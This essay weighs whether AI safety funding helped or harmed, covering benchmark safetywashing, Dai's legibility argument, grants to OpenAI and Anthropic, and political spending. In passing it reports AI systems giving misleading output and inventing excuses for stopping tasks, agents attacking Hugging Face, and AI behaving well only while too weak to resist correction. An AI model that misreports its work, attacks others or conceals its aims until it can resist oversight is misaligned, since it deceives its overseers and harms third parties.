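A 2024 paper, *Safetywashing*, correlated models' scores on safety benchmarks with their general capability and found that many of the safety scores rose closely with capability. On such a benchmark, a developer can get a better safety score by building a more capable model. A later opinion piece on a personal blog, *Alignment and Safety Benchmarks are Cope, and Bring Complacency*, applied this criticism to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which scored very high on alignment benchmarks but, in the blogger's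 view, showed very dangerous traits elsewhere. This is weak evidence that the pattern has continued, because it is one blogger's reading of one model.

The correlation between capability and safety scores doesn't show that safety research speeds up AI. More capable models may do better on a safety test just because they understand the questions better. But the correlation does make a rising safety score poor evidence that a grant worked. A funder could learn more by comparing two versions of a model, one trained with the new method and one without. If the method raises only the safety score, the research improved safety, but if it raises general capability too, the research also helped to build a stronger model.

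### Fixing the faults that leaders can see

Dai's own argument, from November 2025, would apply even to research that made no model more capable. He calls a safety problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers can readily understand it. A problem is *illegible* if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. With its unstated steps filled in, the argument runs:

1. Leaders probably won't release a very capable AI, or allow its release, while they can see that legible problems remain unsolved.
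2. They may well release it while illegible problems remain unsolved, because they don't recognise those problems.
3. So work that solves the legible problems sooner brings the release forward.
4. Some of the illegible problems could cause an existential catastrophe, and researchers need the time before release to solve them.
5. Therefore work on highly legible problems has "low or even negative expected value" for preventing an existential catastrophe.

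Solving a safety problem could do harm if it brings the release forward. If leaders would delay release until the legible problems were solved, somebody would solve them before release anyway. Solving them a year early would then make the system no safer at release, and would leave a year less to work on the other problems.

Dai's examples of legible problems include a model that helps terrorists build biological weapons and one that says it wants humanity to go extinct. He at first declined to give examples of illegible problems, because most readers would not understand or would dismiss them. After many requests, he published a list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. It includes dangers from the way people and AI systems interact, and the possibility that our choices could influence universes much larger than our own.

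According to Dai, the best use of effort is to make illegible problems legible. Trying to solve an obscure problem directly will probably fail, and even a good solution may never be used in a released system if the people in charge don't see the need for it. If they do see the problem, they will want to wait for a solution, so Dai thinks making a problem legible is almost as good as solving it.

This also means that research on a problem can turn from helpful to harmful without the research itself changing, because once leaders understand the problem, solving it removes a reason to wait. Dai wants researchers to move on at that point if other illegible problems remain, though he recognises that institutions and careers make it hard to switch. He similarly thinks MIRI's case for a halt rests too heavily on takeover by misaligned AI. He worries that after a breakthrough in alignment, the public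 would no longer accept that case, even if other grave problems were still unsolved.

Dai arrived at the argument while trying to work out why he felt bad about the news that Carlsmith, a philosopher, was leaving Open Philanthropy to help Anthropic design Claude's character and the document that describes it. Dai had often said he wanted more philosophers to work on AI safety, but he realised he wanted them to work on problems that leaders couldn't yet see.

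### Whether leaders would wait

The replies to Dai mostly dispute the premise that leaders will hold back a system with visible faults. One commenter called this "the halt assumption" and noted that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok had its "MechaHitler" incident. Another expected competition to push companies to release a system even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance that it had catastrophic unsolved safety problems.

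There is more recent evidence of companies releasing models with known kinds of faults. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, both of which Anthropic had released, quite often produced extremely misleading output on very hard tasks and sometimes made up nonsensical excuses for stopping early. This account is based mostly on the author's own experience.

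These cases are weaker evidence against the premise than they seem, because none of the models could plausibly have ended the world. As one participant in the thread said, current releases "just aren't that dangerous". Leaders who tolerated a misleading coding assistant might still hold back a system they believed could kill people. Companies also had stronger commercial reasons to fix visible safety faults after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

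It helps to separate two dates. Let L be the date when researchers solve the last legible problem, and R the date when leaders lose patience and release the system regardless. Then

release date = the earlier of L and R.

Suppose a grant moves L from 2031 to 2030. If leaders would wait until 2032, the grant brings the release forward by a year, as Dai fears. If they would lose patience in 2029, they release the system that year with or without the grant, and whatever the researchers have finished by then makes it safer. Whether the grant does good or harm depends on how patient leaders are, which is unrelated to the quality of the research.

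Dai replied to the sceptics that the conclusion would still follow if they replaced "legible safety problems" with "safety problems that are actually likely to gate deployment". This is right, but the conclusion then covers much less research. A funder has to know which problems would delay a release, and many important ones might not. One commenter, using Carlsmith's job as an example, argued that a mediocre document describing Claude's character is very unlikely to make Anthropic slow down, so without Carlsmith the document would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as fast.

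Another reader pointed out that a catastrophe could start while a company is still training or testing a model. If that is the main danger, an earlier release does less harm than Dai supposes, and his argument leaves out the value of research that makes a model safer while it is still inside the company.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought Dai's conclusion was close to right but gave a different reason. He worried less about false confidence than about researchers making the illegible problems worse while working on the legible ones. His main example was RLHF. He was suspicious of any argument that a straightforward improvement is bad because other people will respond badly to it. Dai answered that the case against making AI more capable has the same form, since even a very capable system does harm only if someone releases it too early or fails to secure it. Wentworth's argument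 doesn't depend on how leaders behave, so the doubts about the halt assumption don't affect it, but it applies only to methods that hide faults.

### Easier problems, and problems that only some people can see

Christiano's defence of RLHF also answers Dai's more general argument. If researchers have to solve a legible problem before they can make progress on an illegible one, avoiding the legible problem delays both. Dai responded by questioning how far the harder problem depends on the easier one. He would also ask Christiano whether there are problems even less legible than aligning very capable systems, which would be safer and more valuable to work on. A grantee who relies on the prerequisite argument should therefore be able to name the harder problem and say what the easier work will teach about it. "We will learn to align current models" isn't enough, because a company can say the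 same about its product.

Legibility also comes in degrees, as Dai acknowledges. One commenter suggested that when leaders half understand a problem, trying to solve it may be a good way to make it clearer to them. An attempt can show that a model misbehaves in a particular way, and that both the obvious fix and the next one fail. Another reader made a similar point about attempts to stop users from talking a model out of its safeguards. If the defences keep failing, the research gives governments a reason to be more cautious.

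It also matters who can see the problem, and when. A commenter compared Dai's argument with a 2023 talk in which Buck Shlegeris imagines a company that is close to deploying an AI that would transform the world. Its competitors are not far behind, and it is handling alignment as sensibly as it can. Shlegeris asks what technical research he could do now to improve the company's plan. The commenter took him to be looking for problems that researchers can already see but that companies will recognise only shortly before they need the answers.

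On this reading, which the commenter offered tentatively, Shlegeris could accept most of Dai's logic. They would disagree about which problems leaders already see and which they will come to see in time. Dai doubts that leaders will ever notice some of the philosophical problems on their own. Many researchers who study current models expect misbehaviour to become obvious as the models improve, and want solutions ready when it does.

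Dai compares legible and illegible problems "all else being equal", including how easy they are to solve, but a problem that people understand is usually easier to work on. Researchers can reproduce it in a small model, try a fix and check the result. One commenter therefore thought safety work is most valuable just before AI becomes dangerously capable, when researchers can demonstrate the worst problems in experiments. If a grant makes such a problem ten times easier to solve, it could be worth losing some time elsewhere.

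The part of Dai's proposal that holds up best came out of his exchange with a commenter, Will Petillo. As Dai later summarised it, if someone persuaded decision-makers that there are probably important problems neither they nor their advisers can see, they would have a reason to be careful even after researchers had fixed every fault they knew about. Funders wouldn't have to pick the right obscure problem in advance, but it is a lot to ask of leaders that they act on a danger nobody can describe to them.

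### Work that a company would have paid for

AI companies have commercial reasons to make their models safe. A model that harms people can damage the company's brand and lead to lawsuits or new laws. After the Hugging Face attack, one writer set out the consequences using a simple economic model, in which a company spends on safety until another dollar there earns no more than another dollar spent on capability.

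In symbols, let s be what the company spends on commercially useful safety work, and g what donors spend on work that serves the company equally well. The commercial benefit, B, depends on the total. The company then chooses s so that

B′(s + g) = k,

where B′ is the benefit of one more dollar of safety work and k is the benefit of one more dollar spent on capability. If k stays about the same, the equation fixes the total, s + g, and every dollar that donors add is a dollar the company can save. A company that would have spent $100 million by itself spends $80 million once donors supply $20 million of equivalent work. The total stays at $100 million, and the company has $20 million more to spend on capability. The donors add to the total only if they give more than $100 million.

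This is displacement, with the company in place of the other donor. Likewise, a talented safety researcher saves the company money by taking a job that it would have filled anyway but would have had to pay more to fill equally well.

The writer makes several exceptions:

- Somebody who cares about catastrophes may do the same job better than a replacement who only wants good scores on safety metrics. The replacement might cover up problems in a way that produces deceptive AI.
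- Some companies may spend more on preventing catastrophes than their commercial interests require.
- Some work is useful mainly for preventing a catastrophe and does little to protect a product, so companies have little reason to pay for it.
- The money that a company saves is small, because safety budgets are small. A donor who thinks the company will use the money well, as a supporter of the developer-led theory might, can even count the saving as a benefit.

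Publishing the work makes the problem somewhat larger, because a free method can save money at every company that uses it.

The model also depends on outside work being a good substitute for inside work, which it often isn't. An outside evaluation of a company's AI model is valuable because it is independent, so the company can't replace it with its own evaluation, however much it spends. A company also may not notice outside research or trust it enough to cut a team. The model fits best where a grantee produces a finished tool or training method that a company can adopt.

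The writer doesn't think displacement has wasted much donor money so far, because until recently companies had little commercial reason to do work that bears on an existential catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack made safety and security much more valuable to them. If that change lasts, displacement will grow even if donors keep funding the same things, because companies will want more of the same work. The writer's rule of thumb is that a project is much less useful if a company might well produce something similar within a couple of months.

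The clearest evidence that a grant displaced a company's own safety work would be that the company had budgeted for the same work, then cancelled it or moved the staff to capability research when the grantee's version appeared. Companies rarely publish such decisions, but former employees may know about them.

Applications that narrowly missed funding would also help show whether grants add research that wouldn't otherwise happen. If companies soon did most of that work themselves, they would probably have done the similar projects that won grants too. If nobody did it, the grants probably added something. A company publishing similar work after a grantee does is weaker evidence that it would have done the work anyway, since it may have got the idea from the grantee.

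### Small failures that alert governments

The same writer describes a second equilibrium that can cancel the benefit even of safety work no company would have paid for. Visible failures make companies, governments and the public more aware of the risk, which leads to more safety work and more rules. These prevent further failures, so people relax and spend less on safety. Effort settles at the level that seems adequate for the failures people have seen. The actual danger may be much greater, for example if an AI system behaves well only while it is too weak to resist correction.

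According to this account, AI systems needed more safety effort as they became more capable and harder to align, but OpenAI's effort fell behind. This resulted in the Hugging Face attack, which sharply raised awareness. The writer doesn't expect a smooth adjustment, because a failure can surface suddenly after developers have missed the early signs, and governments can do too little or too much in response.

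If this is right, a grant that prevents a few embarrassing failures may also prevent the reaction they would have caused. Suppose, as an invented example, that there is a 30% chance of a serious but contained incident, and that the chance of a strong international agreement is 40% after such an incident and 10% otherwise. The overall chance of an agreement is then 19%. Research that cuts the chance of the incident to 20% also cuts the chance of an agreement to 16%. On Greenblatt's estimates, a strong agreement lowers the risk of AI takeover by about 26 percentage points, so making one three points less likely adds about 0.8 points to that risk. To reduce the risk overall, the research would have to lower it by more than 0.8 points in some other way.

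The result in this example depends mostly on the assumed jump from 10% to 40%. A little evidence suggests that incidents don't persuade politicians by themselves. A friend of the writer, who does policy work in Germany, found that politicians were often shocked when he explained the Hugging Face attack in detail, which suggests that the headlines had left many of them fairly calm. If an incident has much effect only when somebody is ready to explain it, then preventing one gives up less influence on politicians where nobody is ready. Incidents also hurt people, and a panicked government may pass bad rules or decide to race harder.

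The writer thinks the harm from preventing failures is small in any case. An unfixed fault might only cause a minor incident early on, which would prompt companies to do the work that prevents a major one. And relying on failures to prompt safety work can't protect anyone once an AI system is able to take over, since the next serious failure might leave nobody able to respond. Someone who expects AI to reach that point very soon should care less about preserving warnings and more about having methods that work.

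### Which research escapes

The mechanisms apply more strongly to some kinds of research than to others. The entries in this table are judgements, and a particular project may differ from others of its kind.

| Kind of research | Makes models more useful | Removes a reason to delay release | Company would pay for it | Prevents warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training current models to be helpful and refuse harmful requests | Strongly | Yes, if leaders would wait | Largely | Yes |
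| Tests that expose misbehaviour | Slightly, if developers train against them | Only if developers then fix the fault | Partly, but not independent tests | Not if the results are public |
| Ambitious work on aligning much more capable systems | Possibly | Little, until leaders see the problem | Little | Little |
| Explaining obscure problems to decision-makers | Hardly | No, it may add a reason | Hardly | No |
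| Methods for verifying a treaty | Hardly | No | Little | No |

All four mechanisms apply to training current models to behave well, and companies already have the most reason to pay for this work. But most of the objections to a grant for it disappear if leaders would release the model regardless and the grantee finds a fault that no company was looking for.

The effect of tests is less clear than the table suggests. A public demonstration that a model deceives its users can alarm people who would otherwise not have heard of the problem. But if the developer receives the result privately and fixes the fault before anyone is hurt, the test prevents a failure that would have warned the public. Under the two-equilibria argument, such tests are therefore most clearly useful once AI systems are nearly capable of taking over, when a larger public failure would be too dangerous to risk. Before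 then, their value depends largely on whether the grantee can publish the results.

Ambitious alignment research and treaty verification rank highest as funding options. The writer recommends funding verification and policy advocacy, partly because advocacy is more neglected than technical research. But even work on obscure problems can make a pause harder to agree on. A commenter in *Wei Dai's Shortform* worries that a movement to solve these problems could create a group of people whose jobs and status depend on having promising solutions. If the problems turn out to need a long pause, those people may be slow to admit it. The commenter suggests saying early on that researchers may not be able to solve the problems in time without a pause.

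## What early funding of AI companies and the safety field did

Some critics think that people who feared very capable AI did a great deal to bring it about. They argue that the warnings of these people convinced ambitious founders that such systems were possible and would be immensely powerful, and that donors who shared the fear then gave the new companies money, directors and staff. The payments and appointments are mostly on public record. Their effect is much harder to establish, because it depends on what the companies and their competitors would have done without them.

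### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, which was then purely a nonprofit. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), it expected the main benefit to come from a partnership with OpenAI, though it also expected the money itself to do some good. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work jointly with one other member. OpenAI had originally asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed this arrangement in response.

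Open Philanthropy reasoned that a few organisations in industry were trying to build AI that would transform the world, and that anyone who wanted to reduce the risks would need to work with them. OpenAI and DeepMind, which is now part of Google, seemed the best candidates. If such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence on events than any group working only on risk. A funder close to it could encourage alignment research, make concern about AI risk more respectable among researchers, and respond to events nobody could foresee in 2017. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week.

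Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers to judge that OpenAI and DeepMind were the best candidates, so these relationships matter to the argument for the grant as well as to whether it was proper. Disclosing them allowed readers to discount the advice but didn't give Open Philanthropy an independent opinion.

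The OpenAI grant was very large for the field. By comparison, MIRI received $3.75 million over three years that October, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the OpenAI grant was larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. He suspected that the money mattered little to OpenAI, and that its real gain was Open Philanthropy's public backing for its claim to be a safety venture.

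In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm and Microsoft invested $1 billion. Two years later the Amodeis left to found Anthropic. Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela Amodei, resigned from OpenAI's board because of the conflict of interest, and Helen Toner, who had worked for him, took the seat (Landau-Taylor, *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, 2025). In November 2023 Toner and other directors fired Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. He soon returned, and she left the board. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic (Longterm Wiki, *Anthropic*).

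The board seat's failure is some evidence against the original bet, though weaker evidence than it looks in hindsight. One defender of the grant pointed out that when the board dismissed Altman, prediction markets gave a substantial chance that he would not return. If he had stayed out, few people would now call the seat worthless.

Open Philanthropy planned to review informally each year, and in more depth after three years, whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. When Moskovitz later defended the grant online, he relied on old messages and a conversation with Karnofsky. He wrote that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and had encouraged OpenAI's other leaders to spend time on them. He added that it is hard to show what any one director changed, and that he wasn't sure what he could legally share.

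In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Karnofsky agreed that faster AI progress leaves less time to prepare, but he did not accept that OpenAI had been a negative force. He thought it was probably much more interested in the risks than whatever company would have taken its place, though nobody can check this directly.

### Whether OpenAI needed the money

Moskovitz puts the chance that OpenAI would not have started without Open Philanthropy's grant at "effectively 0%", and thinks critics are wrong to imagine that the grant helped bring it into existence. He thinks that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have run short of money earlier, and so would have raised its next round and created its for-profit arm sooner. Its original backers might also have given more. He hopes Open Philanthropy's participation slowed the acceleration of AI.

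A commenter in *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* asked whether, without the grant, OpenAI would have had a result impressive enough to attract Microsoft before its money ran out. The commenter compared research at the frontier to drawing balls from an urn, where each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a winner. The grant pays for 30 more draws. If OpenAI already has M million dollars, the grant makes the difference only when the first M draws all fail and one of the next 30 succeeds, so it raises the chance of a winner by

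0.99ᴹ × (1 − 0.99³⁰).

The effect is 26 percentage points with no other money, about 10 points with $100 million, and about a thousandth of a point with $1 billion. The commenter accepted that the effect would be small if OpenAI had access to much more than $30 million. Moskovitz still rejected the analogy. He had sat on the board of Vicarious, another AI research company, and seen it raise many rounds of funding on a good story and small milestones.

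OpenAI's founders had announced pledges of $1 billion, but it isn't clear how much of that OpenAI could have used. TechCrunch (2023) found a $5 million donation from a foundation called Aphorism and at least $800,000 of cloud computing from Amazon and Microsoft. It found no record of money from Peter Thiel, one of the announced backers, and OpenAI would not discuss what some others gave. In 2017 OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing, about a quarter of its expenses, so it spent roughly $32 million in total. A $10 million instalment would have covered nearly a third of that.

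So the grant was a substantial part of OpenAI's income, contrary to Hoffman's suspicion. This doesn't show that OpenAI would have gone without the money if the grant had been refused. Moskovitz remembers Altman's approach as a friendly invitation that could be declined without hard feelings. If he remembers correctly, OpenAI was not desperate, but he is defending his own decision.

Donors' cash also probably didn't become the for-profit's starting capital. Tax filings described in TechCrunch's *The nonprofits accelerating Sam Altman’s AI vision* (2023) indicate that the nonprofit kept its financial assets, worth tens of millions of dollars. But the for-profit could still have benefited from research that donations had paid for. By late 2025 the nonprofit's foundation held equity worth roughly $130 billion, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits*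 (2025), and some of that may now pay for safety work. Forbes India reports that neither Moskovitz nor the foundation he shares with his wife owns any of OpenAI.

The endorsement may have mattered more than the cash. One participant in a later debate guessed that staff who came to OpenAI from the safety movement had brought very capable AI forward by six months to three years, but thought only a minority of them were there because of the grant. Blaming the grant for this acceleration would require showing that the endorsement brought in people who would otherwise have stayed away, and that OpenAI couldn't have hired others as good. Nobody seems to have systematically asked the employees about this.

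### The investments in Anthropic

Anthropic's first large investors came from the same circle. In 2021 Tallinn led the company's first major round, of $124 million, and Moskovitz took part. Tallinn had met regularly with Amodei and others at OpenAI and offered to support safety research there, but he never put money into OpenAI. He had mixed feelings about Anthropic from the start. Semafor's *Co-founder of Skype invested in hot AI startups but thinks he failed* quotes him as welcoming a company focused on safety but adding that "this is proliferation", because a new competitor might speed up development.

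Both men have tried to keep the investment from giving them a personal financial interest in faster AI. Tallinn says his policy is roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety. Moskovitz moved his stake into a nonprofit vehicle in early 2025, and Forbes India put the stake's value at about $500 million that November. Tuna said any significant return would go back into philanthropy, and she and Moskovitz also wanted to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

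Moskovitz's arrangement is the stronger one, since he cannot change his mind and keep the gains, but it removes only his personal conflict of interest. A philanthropy whose future budget rises with Anthropic's value still has a reason to want Anthropic to do well, including when it considers a grant to a campaign to restrict the company. Tallinn's policy leaves the same problem. One critic told him that investing also looks like endorsement and can make it socially harder to speak against a company later. Another potential investor stayed out of Anthropic for much the same reasons.

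The financial case against the two investors depends on whether Anthropic would have failed, or at least grown more slowly, without them. The critic who questioned Tallinn thought ordinary venture capitalists would probably have supplied a few hundred million dollars anyway, which would make the investors' money both less harmful and less useful. Anthropic's next round, which raised $580 million, is poor evidence that outsiders were keen, because most of the money came from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried. He was then the second-largest donor in effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible, and he later went to prison for fraud. Money from the movement, broadly understood, therefore dominated both rounds. With their records, the Amodeis might easily have persuaded other investors, but they hadn't yet needed to.

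### The charge that the field started the race

Landau-Taylor, who studies industrial economics and has long known the movement, argues that the damage began well before these deals. His account begins with the Rationalists, a community that formed around Yudkowsky's essays on how to think well. Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, had donated to Yudkowsky's institute, now MIRI, and met DeepMind's founder at one of its events. Tallinn was also an early DeepMind investor. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference held by the Future of Life Institute, which publicises AI risk, and helped found OpenAI a few months later.

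From 2015 until 2022, leaders of effective altruism also openly encouraged AI companies to recruit at the movement's conferences. Landau-Taylor believes this recruiting has supplied a substantial fraction of the companies' best researchers. Others in the movement began to criticise the companies publicly in 2022, but the recruiting never fully stopped.

He also thinks they should have foreseen this. In 2013 he asked two leading Rationalists, one of them then the head of MIRI, whether their campaign might inspire people to speed up the research they feared. Both said this was entirely plausible, and neither argued that the benefits would outweigh the harm. He is the only source for the conversation, but the worry was common enough that he didn't think it was original even then. He expects the same mistake to happen again with governments, and predicts that officials who come to believe AI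 is the key to the future will pay the military to develop it.

Landau-Taylor himself sees no good reason to expect superintelligence soon. He is judging the movement by its own standards, so his charge can be correct even if the race does no great harm. But the charge does require that the race would have started later or gone more slowly without the movement, and the essay supports this claim much less well. It shows who met whom and who took up whose ideas, which is good evidence that the movement affected which people founded which companies. It gives little evidence of what Google, Microsoft or other investors would have done with the same researchers if those companies had never existed.

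Yudkowsky has been at least as harsh about OpenAI. He once wrote that its launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival". More recently he seems to have changed his mind about the size of the loss. In a reply under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he wrote that in hindsight the needle "started at 'Dead'" and stayed there whatever MIRI or Open Philanthropy tried. On that view, neither the early funding nor anything else changed humanity's prospects much, so it would be odd to call the funding's effects disastrous, though one could still call the funding reckless.

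### Two verdicts on the largest funder

Oliver Habryka runs Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation that builds websites and venues for the Rationalist community. In an April 2025 interview, published by Aceso Under Glass as *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, he argued that Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around 2023. After that, he said, Open Philanthropy could fund only projects that obviously posed little reputational risk, because its staff didn't have enough contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions.

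Habryka added, in the discussion of *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, that he thought the net effect of Open Philanthropy's actions was bad even after allowing for the limits Good Ventures imposed, though he was much less confident about that. He also guessed that Open Philanthropy would have been good for the world if Karnofsky had kept running it. Karnofsky made the OpenAI grant, so it probably isn't the main reason for Habryka's verdict.

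The interviewers themselves called the episode one-sided. Open Philanthropy declined to record its own but sent a written response. One commenter objected that Moskovitz had repeatedly described the reputation story as an oversimplification, and tentatively read him as also feeling morally responsible for what his money paid for. Habryka also has an interest in the matter, since Lightcone is the kind of organisation these funders had stopped supporting. He may still be right, but his verdict covers hundreds of grants, and he would need to say where the money and the people would have gone instead. He knows the field well, but he gives an overall impression, with no calculation that others can check.

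Yudkowsky's complaint is narrower and easier to test. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky (2025) wrote that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists at Oxford had expected AI too late and thought it too safe, and that people with these views had controlled the money. His examples were a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, which gave 2050 as the median date for transformative AI, and a report in which Carlsmith estimated the risk of catastrophe at about 5%. He recalled staff telling him that MIRI's chances of a grant would depend on such views. Because he had been saying this in private, he asked insiders to correct him with evidence that anyone who expected AI sooner or feared it more had controlled substantial funding or publicity before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

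The clearest correction to Yudkowsky's account came from a respondent who had asked eight people at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute in 2017 to plot their forecasts without seeing each other's. Their median dates for human-level AI were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle value, 2034, is much earlier than his account suggests. Another respondent noted that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who had expected human-level AI in about 15 years, put the risk of existential catastrophe from it at 10%.

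One reply in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* held that most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety funding had targeted scenarios with shorter timelines and higher risk than Yudkowsky described, partly because staff thought they could do more good there. An engineer on a later forecasting report, which pointed to faster progress, confirmed that its basic model had existed since December 2021, which is evidence against the suspicion that Open Philanthropy changed its mind only after ChatGPT. Yudkowsky was mostly unpersuaded. He granted that the staff had been earnest, but thought they had failed to notice how much their beliefs depended on what their funders and friends found respectable.

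In explaining its 2017 grant to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy gave special weight to the possibility of transformative AI within 20 years, so at least one large sum was given with the short-timeline scenario in mind. This doesn't fully answer Yudkowsky, because a funder can act on a scenario it considers unlikely, and Open Philanthropy wrote that it was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of great impact. The grant also suggests that shorter timelines would not necessarily have led to better grants by Yudkowsky's standards, since in this case they were an argument for funding OpenAI.

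### What the field's defenders claim

Defenders of the early funding say that safety-minded staff and directors made the companies more careful. One argued that the grant was an amazingly good trade if it made the race 0.001% faster but OpenAI 5% more focused on alignment. A critic replied that a 0.1% speed-up might do more harm than a 5% change in focus did good, but admitted that a decent counterargument could change his mind. The disagreement is hard to resolve because both sides are guessing at the size of each effect and at how to weigh one against the other.

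Public promises are weak evidence that the funding helped. In 2023 someone cited OpenAI's plan to devote 20% of its computing power to alignment over four years as proof that the grant had worked. But the plan covered only 20% of the power OpenAI had secured by then. With the amount used in training growing about fourfold each year, that would be a tiny part of what the company had by 2027. Anthropic has since changed its own promises. AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* quotes a critic, Khlaaf, who thinks Anthropic is dropping a "veneer of safety" that no longer serves its interests. A defender could reply that a company without staff from the safety field would have promised less. A good test would be a leading AI company with no ties to the safety field, but the three companies that led AI for years all had such ties.

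The claim about evaluations and laws has better support. Defenders credit the field with better staff for government AI safety institutes, independent evaluators such as METR, and training many of the people who now work on AI policy. Landau-Taylor, who thinks the whole strategy has failed, agrees that it has had influence. He notes a $10.5 million grant to the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the US government, and about $15 million in 2024 for small policy groups that increasingly influence state legislation. The groups probably did have influence, since both the defenders and a hostile critic say so.

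If the field was influential enough to shape laws, perhaps it was also influential enough to speed up the race. But a promising AI company can turn to any investor who wants a profit, while in the 2010s hardly anyone outside the field would pay people to test AI systems for catastrophic dangers. Early grants for that testing therefore probably replaced less money that others would have provided. The value of the resulting laws and evaluations, and of a slightly more careful OpenAI, depends on the strategic theory. A supporter of a halt could accept that the grants produced these results and still count the grants as harmful.

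### The view that little would have changed

One sceptic doubts that the field made much difference in either direction. He says films like *The Terminator* had made the idea of dangerous AI familiar long before donors arrived. Companies have their own reasons to find out what their models are doing, because customers don't want an unpredictable product. When Australia's government considered setting up an AI safety institute, it talked mostly about fake pornography and lost jobs, which suggests that it might have considered one without the field's influence. He admits that he knows little about the field's work and dislikes conceding that he was wrong to dismiss its predictions about AI. He thinks the money would have done more good if it had been spent on malaria nets.

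If he is right, early safety funding and advocacy neither started the race nor produced the successes claimed for them, and the remaining objection is that the money and talent could have gone elsewhere. His argument is more convincing for some activities than for others. Companies would plausibly have studied their models' faults for commercial reasons, but it is less plausible that general familiarity with killer robots would have led Musk and Altman to found a nonprofit in 2015 with a mission to build safe AI for everyone's benefit.

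A respondent tried to test the commercial explanation with a quick count of citations to *interpretability* research, which tries to work out what happens inside a model. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had more than OpenAI, and other companies had far fewer. If customers' demands were the whole explanation, one would expect the work to be spread more evenly. But the companies with the closest ties to the safety field are also among the richest and most advanced, so either those ties or those advantages could explain the result. The respondent called it a dumb search and expected people to dispute the criteria.

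### What documents can settle

Available documents establish who paid whom, who held the board seat, what reasons Open Philanthropy gave in 2017, and which relationships it disclosed. They also show that OpenAI was a nonprofit when it received the money and that Moskovitz moved his Anthropic shares.

Other questions have answers in documents that the people involved haven't published. OpenAI's accounts and its backers' pledge letters would show how much money it could have drawn on in 2017, which would largely decide the argument about the urn. Board minutes would show what Karnofsky asked for and whether OpenAI did it. Records of Anthropic's 2021 fundraising would show whether other investors had made offers. Internal forecasts and grant memos from before 2022 could answer Yudkowsky's question about whose beliefs controlled the grants.

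Some founders have said what inspired them, but they can't know whether, without the safety field, someone else would have started a similar company a year or two later, or how careful that company would have been. The charge that the field started the race depends on these unknowns. The documents make it hard to deny that the field helped create OpenAI and Anthropic as they are, but they don't show whether very capable AI would otherwise have come later, or at about the same time from companies that worried less about it.

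## Whether political spending wins more than it provokes

Unlike the early grants to AI companies, political spending happens in public, where opponents can respond to it. A failed campaign may change nothing, or it may provoke enough backlash to leave its cause worse off. The 2026 US midterm elections were the first large test of AI-related political spending. We know who won, but how the spending affected the results is much less clear.

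### Why a popular movement might do harm

By September 2025, some safety advocates had lost patience with quiet lobbying and wanted to organise the public to pressure politicians. Leicht argued in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that this would probably do more harm than good.

Leicht's main worry was that the founders would lose control of the movement. Most people who want AI regulated are thinking of jobs, the environment, inequality or the power of big technology companies, so a mass movement has to appeal to those concerns. But the policies that would reduce catastrophic risk keep changing with the technology. A movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would already have been out of date. Experts can drop an old demand, but members of a movement may see that as betrayal. Members also can't tell whether they are succeeding, because they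 can't observe a fall in the risk of extinction. Road-safety campaigners, by contrast, could count deaths, which let them move from seat belts to speed limits. Leicht therefore expected members to drift towards simpler, more popular demands, which politicians could satisfy without doing much about the gravest dangers.

Leicht also thought that organising the public would make its existing support less credible. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. He thinks the ban's opponents succeeded because senators believed their opposition was genuine. If donors had been building a movement on the populist right beforehand, supporters of the ban could have dismissed the angry calls as paid for. Administration officials were already tracking the money behind safety groups and discounting advice they could link to the large funders.

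Finally, he expected officials to blame expert groups for the movement's worst moments. A movement's extreme wing can help or hurt its moderates, which researchers call the *radical flank effect*. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested it in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), using two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total, one about animal rights and one about climate. Participants read about a moderate group and another group in the same movement, whose tactics or aims were sometimes radical. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, made the moderates look less extreme by comparison and increased support for them, but radical aims didn't have that effect.

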